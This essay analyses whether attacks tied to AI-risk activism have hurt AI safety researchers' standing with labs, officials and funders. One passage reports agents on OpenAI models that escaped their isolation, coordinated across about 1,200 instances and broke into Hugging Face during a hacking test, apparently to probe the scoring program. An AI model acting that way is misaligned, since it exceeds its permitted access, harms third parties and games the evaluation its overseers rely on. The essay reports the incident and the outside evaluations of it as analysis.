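Surveys measure average opinion, but a lab or agency usually needs several people to agree before it works with an outsider, and any one of them may be able to stop it. In a hypothetical case, suppose five people must approve a project and each has a 2% chance of objecting. If an attack in the news raises each person's chance to 5%, the chance of at least one objection rises from about 10% to about 23%. That can happen even if the others like the researcher more than before, because their enthusiasm doesn't cancel a veto.

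Officials also have a personal incentive to avoid contact. An official who meets a researcher may have to explain it to a minister if both their names later appear in a story about extremists, while declining the meeting is safe. A survey respondent risks nothing by saying she supports Friends of the Earth, so her answer is weak evidence of what she would do if her job depended on it.

The people in these studies were also bystanders, not targets like the employees whose cars the invented climate activists stoned. Some of the OpenAI staff who would work with outside safety researchers were in the building when the company told everyone to stay inside. They may find it harder than a stranger would to see a moderate critic as reasonable by contrast.

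On the other hand, a lab's staff know far more about the field than the public does. They have often read the researcher's papers or worked with her, and they can call someone who has. This makes it easier for them to distinguish her from an attacker, so surveys of the public could overstate the damage as easily as understate it.

The little evidence about partners themselves also conflicts. Wasow cites a study by Rojas of Black-led protests at American universities, which found that more disruptive protests made sympathetic administrators less able or willing to support the movement's aims. Those administrators fairly closely resemble a lab manager who privately agrees with AI safety researchers. But Social Change Lab describes research by Haines on civil rights funding in the 1960s, which found that white donors gave more to moderate Black organizations as radical ones became prominent.

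Haines's "radicals" included Martin Luther King's Southern Christian Leadership Conference, which was committed to nonviolence, so his finding is also about disruption. Donors can also move between groups while still supporting the cause, whereas an administrator who backs away from a protest may have no moderate group to turn to. It is quite possible that, in the same decade, sympathetic donors were drawn to moderates and wavering voters were driven from the moderates' allied parties.

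Many technical researchers belong to no protest movement, so they may not count as a movement's moderates. Simpson and colleagues leave open whether a radical flank affects neighboring movements, and note that people draw vague boundaries around such categories. A researcher whom nobody associates with activists neither benefits from contrast with a violent fringe nor suffers from being grouped with it. Critics remove that protection when they describe everyone worried about AI as one movement.

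### Whether disavowal helps

Movements usually respond to an attack by disavowing it, as PauseAI did in April 2026. The theory of contrast implies that this should help, because people learn from a disavowal that there are two groups and that one rejects the other. Simpson and colleagues expect that a disavowal would have strengthened the effect they found, but they didn't test this. The peaceful groups in their experiments gained a little support without ever mentioning the radical ones.

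A disavowal could also do harm. It reaches some people who hadn't heard of any connection, and a group that keeps denying ties to an attacker gives reporters a reason to keep printing the two names together. Readers may also discount a disavowal because it is easy to make, and most groups can't point to anything harder to do, such as an earlier expulsion.

A proper test would show some people only the news of an attack, and others the same news with a disavowal. A third set could read that the peaceful group had expelled the attacker a year earlier. The researchers would wait a couple of weeks before asking people about that group, to give assimilation time to occur. If the effect were as small as the ones Simpson and colleagues found, the test would need around 800 people in each set to detect it reliably.

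It would be easy to recruit that many members of the public, but far fewer people decide which outside researchers a frontier lab or a government institute will work with. A survey of 40 of them could detect only a very large effect. Records of whom they have funded, hired and given access to their models are likely to be better evidence about them than any experiment.

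## How labs, governments and researchers have treated the field

On December 5, 2022, LessWrong user Yitz predicted that by the end of 2025 a current or former rationalist or effective altruist would commit a serious crime "with the intention of halting capabilities gain at some company or another." Capabilities gain means progress in making AI systems more powerful. Yitz also predicted how such a crime by a forum member would affect the field's working relationships. The post's date comes from GreaterWrong (2022), an alternative site for reading LessWrong.

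Yitz said that the crime would achieve nothing, that everyone would agree it was neither rational nor altruistic, and that the press coverage would be predictable. It would make AI governance work "a bit harder" and further dampen "communications between safety and capabilities researchers", but otherwise "things pretty much move on."

### Whether the forecast came true

Three years later, in *Grading my 2022 predictions for 2025* (2025), Yitz gave this prediction an A, citing the Zizians. One commenter pointed out that neither the Zizians' victims nor their apparent motives had anything to do with AI, and doubted that the killings had affected how safety and capabilities researchers talk to each other. Another thought the press had been kinder than Yitz forecast, often presenting the Zizians as a fringe that the rationalists had rejected. Yitz then lowered the grade to D+.

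The commenters were right, because the forecast specified a motive and nobody has shown that the Zizians had it. Sam Kirchner's disappearance from Stop AI fell within the deadline and concerned an AI company, but he is accused of making a threat, and his group spent much of its time denouncing effective altruists. The attack on Sam Altman's home fits the motive best, but it came 100 days after the deadline, and there is no report that Daniel Moreno-Gama ever called himself a rationalist or an effective altruist.

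The second half of the forecast, about damage to working relationships, is more useful than the first. It can be checked against events since April 2026, regardless of how much credit Yitz deserves.

### Threats and guards at the labs

AI labs have become harder to enter. The Wall Street Journal's *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* (July 2026) describes police records of several threats against employees of Anthropic and OpenAI. On April 15, five days after the attack on Altman's home, a man followed an employee into Anthropic's lobby carrying an envelope with an executive's name on it. He told a guard that the executive was "going to be killed" and that he needed to warn someone. The same month, a man who had applied to Anthropic under a fake name allegedly posted a threat to skin its employees' children as punishment for what he considered the theft of his work.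 He said he had no real desire to hurt anyone, and police made no arrest. In June, a man in Oklahoma who wanted a refund wrote that he would bring his pistol to the office to discuss it.

Two of these men had personal grievances against the company, and the man in the lobby may have thought he was helping. The head of Corgi, an AI insurance company, told the Journal that people stop outside its San Francisco cafe every day to shout, sometimes about AI "raising their rents and stealing their water." Alex Karp, who runs the software company Palantir, blames fear of unemployment, according to Entrepreneur's *As Threats Against AI Executives Surge, Tech Giants Are Beefing Up Security*. His explanation is a guess, but it fits the anecdotes better than fear of extinction does.

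Liferaft, a company that scans the internet for threats on behalf of large corporations, counted seven times as many digital threats against AI chiefs and data centers in May as in late February, followed by a modest decline in June. Liferaft sells protection against such threats, and the published figure includes neither the starting number nor a breakdown by motive. The figure also combines threats against executives with threats against data centers, which many local people oppose for reasons unrelated to AI safety.

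Spending on guards was rising well before the attack. *Anthropic spent $2.75 million guarding Dario Amodei last year* (Lin, 2026) takes its figure from the company's filing for its stock market listing. The 2025 sum was more than four times Amodei's salary. Palantir's spending on executive protection rose 150% in 2025, to nearly $3 million, and Oracle's rose from $3 million to $5.6 million, according to The Wall Street Journal. The killing of the insurance executive Brian Thompson in December 2024 probably did more to increase this spending than anything connected with AI risk.

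Some executives have also stopped talking about AI in public to avoid attention, and others who used to warn about job losses now emphasize the benefits. They have become less candid, though the warnings they dropped were mostly about employment. Guards and badge checks affect outside researchers much less, because many of them study a company's models over the internet and rarely visit its offices.

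### Anthropic's monitoring of activists

In October 2026 the investigative reporter Boguslaw wrote in The American Prospect that Anthropic was building an extensive system to monitor activists who oppose rapid AI development. He called its approach "pre-crime", after the science fiction idea of arresting people for crimes they haven't yet committed. Anthropic did not answer his request for comment. In July it had told the Journal that it follows worrying behavior through a "person-of-interest process" to notice escalation early. The Journal found that Anthropic's security staff were already tracking several of the people the company reported to police.

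Anthropic has advertised for an *Enterprise Threat Intelligence Lead, Global Safety, Intelligence & Security* to track global threats, including geopolitical instability, terrorism, crime, activism and spying by foreign states. It had earlier advertised for a *Protective Intelligence Specialist* to watch social media and the dark web and to lead investigations of "persons of interest". That earlier posting was online by November 2025, five months before the attack on Altman's home.

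Anthropic was already monitoring protests in about 2024, the year Stop AI began, so the monitoring can hardly have started because of Kirchner or Moreno-Gama. Boguslaw found a 2025 podcast in which Keon Ellison, who manages Anthropic's security operations center, described an executive's trip to a large city the previous year. Samdesk, a company that sells risk alerts, gave Anthropic about an hour's notice that organizers had moved a protest forward. Anthropic sent the executive by another route to a service entrance at the hotel.

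Rerouting a car around a demonstration is ordinary corporate caution, and "pre-crime" is a strong term for it. Boguslaw's other example is harder to judge. Anthropic told police that a man had written to its chatbot, Claude, that he had bought a rifle and had Amodei "in his sights". The man later told The San Francisco Standard that he was joking. Most people would want a company to report a message like that, but Anthropic cited its internal policy and refused to show police the messages, so they could not judge for themselves whether he was serious. Common Dreams' *Anthropic Building a 'Pre-Crime' System to Surveil Anti-AI Dissenters, Investigation Shows* dates the call to 2025 and quotes Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, who has some sympathy for the company because it may be liable if it stays silent and someone dies. Goldman thinks that as AI companies become more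 hated, they will feel pressure to report people whom the police have no reason to pursue.

A security team that lists activism alongside terrorism should explain why. It may mean only that a blocked door and a bomb threat can both keep staff from getting to work. But without that explanation, an analyst using the list could easily start treating a peaceful PauseAI member as a milder sort of terrorist, making guilt by association part of the team's routine.

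There is no report that Anthropic has used a security file to refuse a researcher access to its models or to reject a job applicant. The two postings are about protecting people and buildings, and protesters are most exposed to the monitoring. A researcher who also goes to demonstrations might reasonably wonder whether the company keeps a file on her. If that worry led her to skip a demonstration or tone down a critical paper, outsiders would not know.

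### Outside researchers after the attack

The best evidence against Yitz's forecast comes from OpenAI, whose offices the attacker allegedly threatened to burn down. In July 2026, during a test of hacking ability, agents running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI published a report on the incident on August 26. Two AI safety nonprofits published their own reports the same day: METR, which measures what AI systems can do, and Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that might not be trustworthy.

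METR reported that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. It concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test's scoring program worked. An outsider can't reach such a conclusion without records of what the agents wrote to each other, which the company running the agents controls. The findings also embarrassed OpenAI.

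METR and Redwood are close to the center of the network that critics complain about. METR began as a team inside the Alignment Research Center, which the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano founded, and Redwood has received millions of dollars from Dustin Moskovitz's philanthropy. In August, OpenAI let both groups examine its worst accident, which suggests that it had not decided after April to keep such people at a distance.

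OpenAI might still have worked with METR and Redwood reluctantly. After its agents attacked another company, it badly needed someone credible to confirm its account, and few organizations could do the work. METR and Redwood had also been dealing with the labs for years. A reputational problem would probably hurt an unknown postdoc with an unfamiliar affiliation long before it hurt them.

In September the labs promised to go further. On the 12th, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay proposing that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that companies coordinate on the speed of progress, and that governments cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to the first proposal without waiting for anyone else. According to the news agency ANI, Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would match the commitment.

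A promise to embed evaluators is weaker evidence than METR's finished report. But embedded evaluators would have office access and work alongside capabilities researchers, which is nearly the opposite of reduced communication. It would be strange for labs to offer this to a field they thought produced murderers. Security concerns may still affect whom the labs choose, and they will presumably prefer professional evaluators to people who have chained doors shut.

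### The labs' quarrels with safety nonprofits

Relations between OpenAI and some safety advocates worsened, mostly before the attack on Altman's home and for reasons unrelated to it. For *The “guerilla warrior” who taught OpenAI to fight*, Lapowsky interviewed 18 people about Chris Lehane, the executive who took over OpenAI's policy work in August 2024 and later connected the attack with warnings about AI. Under Lehane, the company became much more aggressive toward critics.

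The first major dispute was over SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that OpenAI opposed and the governor vetoed in 2024. Some OpenAI researchers signed a letter supporting the bill, and Jason Kwon, the company's chief of strategy, told staff they were free to do so. The next dispute was over OpenAI's plan to restructure as a for-profit company. Several nonprofits objected, and Encode, a small AI safety group, filed a brief against the plan in a lawsuit Elon Musk had brought.

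OpenAI responded with subpoenas. A sheriff's deputy delivered one to the home of Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel. It demanded his communications with Musk, including any about SB 53, a later safety bill that Encode supported. Calvin thought OpenAI was trying to intimidate the bill's supporters and described the episode as the most stressful time of his career. Kwon called the subpoenas a routine step in litigation, and OpenAI says its legal team, not Lehane, handles such requests.

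The hostility also reached people inside OpenAI. A former employee told Lapowsky that Lehane's growing influence was part of why some safety-focused colleagues left. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher, left in October 2024 because of limits on what he could publish. The company says it values and relies on technical input when it forms its policies. Still, this looks much like what Yitz predicted, although a bill, a lawsuit and a great deal of money caused it, without any crime.

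OpenAI can also cooperate with its critics when it needs to. Common Sense Media, a child safety group, proposed a California ballot measure on AI, and OpenAI introduced a weaker one to compete with it. Common Sense called that a cynical attempt to protect the status quo, but the two later agreed on a joint measure. A lab that can campaign alongside a group that has just insulted it is unlikely to refuse to work with a researcher because a stranger committed a crime, provided that working with her serves the company's interests.

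### Officials and the NIST appointment

The field had earlier met resistance in government over an appointment that had nothing to do with violence. In March 2024 VentureBeat reported, citing unnamed sources, that some staff at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) were threatening to resign over the government's plan to appoint Paul Christiano to its new AI Safety Institute. Christiano had relevant technical experience, having helped develop the technique of training models on human feedback at OpenAI, but the staff feared that his ties to effective altruism would compromise the institute's objectivity.

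The objections were embarrassing, but the Commerce Department still appointed Christiano as the institute's head of AI safety that April. He was a famous researcher with the backing of a cabinet secretary. A less prominent candidate facing the same objections might never have reached the shortlist, and no reporter would have written about it.

NIST's staff were reacting to a reputation that effective altruism had acquired elsewhere. Sam Bankman-Fried, its most famous donor, had been convicted of fraud. In November 2023, an OpenAI board that included people with ties to the movement had fired Sam Altman, who returned within days. Many people in technology and government came to regard effective altruists as fanatical, or at least as bad colleagues. An official who avoids a safety researcher in 2026 might have done the same in 2024, because of this reputation rather than any link to violence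 or fringe groups.

Party politics has also been a burden on the field. In the same 2022 post, Yitz predicted that people would come to associate the term "AI safety" with censorship, that right-wing politicians might shun those who used it, and that AI governance groups would start talking about national security instead. This forecast was more accurate than the one about the crime, though Yitz expected it to come true by 2023. In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. That June the Trump administration dropped "safety" from the name of its own institute, and the commerce secretary complained about censorship and regulation when he announced the change. Both changes came within months of the Zizian arrests, but neither government gave the killings as a reason.

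Officials have kept listening to warnings of extinction since the firebombing, even though Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, linked the attack to those warnings. On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, accusing the frontier labs of "gambling with our lives." Within days, dozens of members of Congress called for action, and Andy Burnham told the House of Commons that AI posed risks to national security, according to *Welcome to the AI doom wars* (Ough, 2026). Politicians who thought the firebombing had discredited such warnings would have kept quiet. Most of the members of Congress who called for action were Democrats, though, so their response is little evidence of how Republicans now see the field.

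### Universities, funders and recruits

There is much less evidence about universities. Stuart Russell and David Krueger publicly supported a member of Stop AI after the lockdown, but both professors were already so well known for their views on AI risk that doing so put little of their reputation at risk. Their actions are a poor guide to what a graduate student looking for a supervisor would do. Nobody appears to have published figures on whether students or departments have turned away from AI safety.

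The main funders seem to have kept supporting the field. Ough describes critics' complaints in September 2026 about the excessive influence of two of them, Moskovitz's Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Jaan Tallinn partly finances. Yitz also judged at the end of 2025 that funding remained strong, but that no new billionaire had joined effective altruism's major donors, contrary to another of the 2022 predictions. Continued support from these donors doesn't show that the field's reputation is intact, because Moskovitz and Tallinn had been funding this work long before the violence and know the people involved. A donor who was considering a first grant in April 2026 and gave elsewhere instead would be better evidence, but much harder to find.

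The most direct account of the effect on job applicants comes from an effective altruist who reported hearing of several people denied jobs in AI policy because of their history in the movement. The writer blamed FTX most of all, then the firing of Altman, then the behavior of some effective altruists working on AI policy, and did not mention violence. A reader asked whether the employers had cited the applicants' history in the movement or people had just assumed it was the reason. The discussion doesn't settle the question, and employers rarely tell rejected applicants that their associations counted against them.

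Another participant in that discussion had the opposite worry, that association with the labs would hurt the reputations of people in AI safety. He had advised them to think twice about joining the labs, because he expected the public to hate AI companies within a few years. Given the threats that the labs have reported, he may be right.

The two sides still hire from each other. Effective altruism's own jobs board lists a security post at Anthropic, *Insider Risk Investigator, Technical and Human Intelligence*, under AI safety and policy. The movement, which some officials avoid, is thus helping to staff the department that watches for threats to the company. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), publicly agreed with Coxon that AI could kill everyone. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) notes that he still works there.

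No one seems to have said publicly that they refused to join or work with AI safety researchers because of the Zizians, Kirchner or the attack on Altman's home. The closest example is Valerie Sizemore's account of Stop AI members who worried about being too closely associated with the group. People have good reasons to keep such a decision private, so the lack of public statements is only weak evidence that it never happens. But people did complain, to reporters and online, about Christiano's appointment and about jobs lost over effective altruism. If violence had become an equally common reason for avoiding the field, a few similar complaints should have surfaced by now.

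### Critics who use the community's history

Some writers use the violence to question the field's credibility. Eight days after Coxon resigned, Duncan (2026) argued in *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse* that readers can't judge how serious the warning is without understanding the subculture it came from. Duncan, a software engineer, mentions a splinter sect that moved onto tugboats and has been linked to six deaths. He also describes workshops that former participants found coercive, a program to breed smarter children, race science, the community's sexual relationships, and a winter ceremony in Berkeley where nearly five hundred people contemplated the end of humanity.

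Duncan reasonably asks who checks the people seeking the public's trust, especially when they marry, fund and employ one another, but the killings add little to that question. A reader can judge whether METR is independent of OpenAI by looking at who pays METR and what it has published, and would learn nothing about this from LaSota's boats. Hubinger puts the odds of extinction within a decade above one in ten, and whether that estimate is sensible depends on his reasons for it.

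Duncan's essay also gives little support to the idea that violence has isolated the field. He complains that the community's alumni work throughout the labs, the safety institutes and the charities that decide what AI safety means. If he is right, they were still there after twenty months of headlines about the Zizians.

Most suspicion of Coxon concerned money and motive. Ough reports that Elon Musk called the episode a "psy op", and that the researcher Parker Thayer saw a well-funded campaign to help Democrats regulate AI. Thayer pointed out that Moskovitz and Tallinn had both invested in Anthropic while funding the people who amplified the warning. Other critics thought the labs wanted regulation to keep out smaller competitors. Axios reports that critics similarly see hypocrisy or marketing when labs warn of catastrophe while spending hundreds of billions of dollars to speed up development.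 None of these accusations depends on the attack on Altman's house.

People who bring up violence tend to list it among other complaints. One podcast guest, whose remarks an effective altruist copied into the discussion about lost jobs, mentioned murders by offshoots of the rationalist community, but he also complained about polyamory, FTX, longtermism, the firing of Altman and lobbying in California. If someone with these complaints declined to work with a safety researcher, even he would find it hard to say which one had decided it.

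### How to separate the causes

A comparison over time could help show whether the attack on Altman's home affected researchers' access to models. Suppose, with invented numbers, that in 2025 the labs approved 30% of requests for special access from researchers with no visible tie to effective altruism, and 20% from researchers with one. The attack hadn't happened yet, so it can't explain that ten-point gap. If the figures for 2026 were 30% and 14%, the gap would have widened by six points. The attack might explain the increase, but so might anything else from 2026 that hurt one group more than the other, such as the quarrel over Coxon.

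Even this comparison is difficult because the numbers are small. If researchers with ties to effective altruism sent 50 requests each year, approvals would have fallen from ten to seven. A drop at least that large would happen by chance about one time in four, even if nobody's attitude had changed. The labs would have to pool their records over several years to detect an effect of this size, and they have not published such records. Protest groups would need a separate count, because a lab that turns away someone from Stop AI may be reacting to the group chaining a door rather than to a crime by somebody else.
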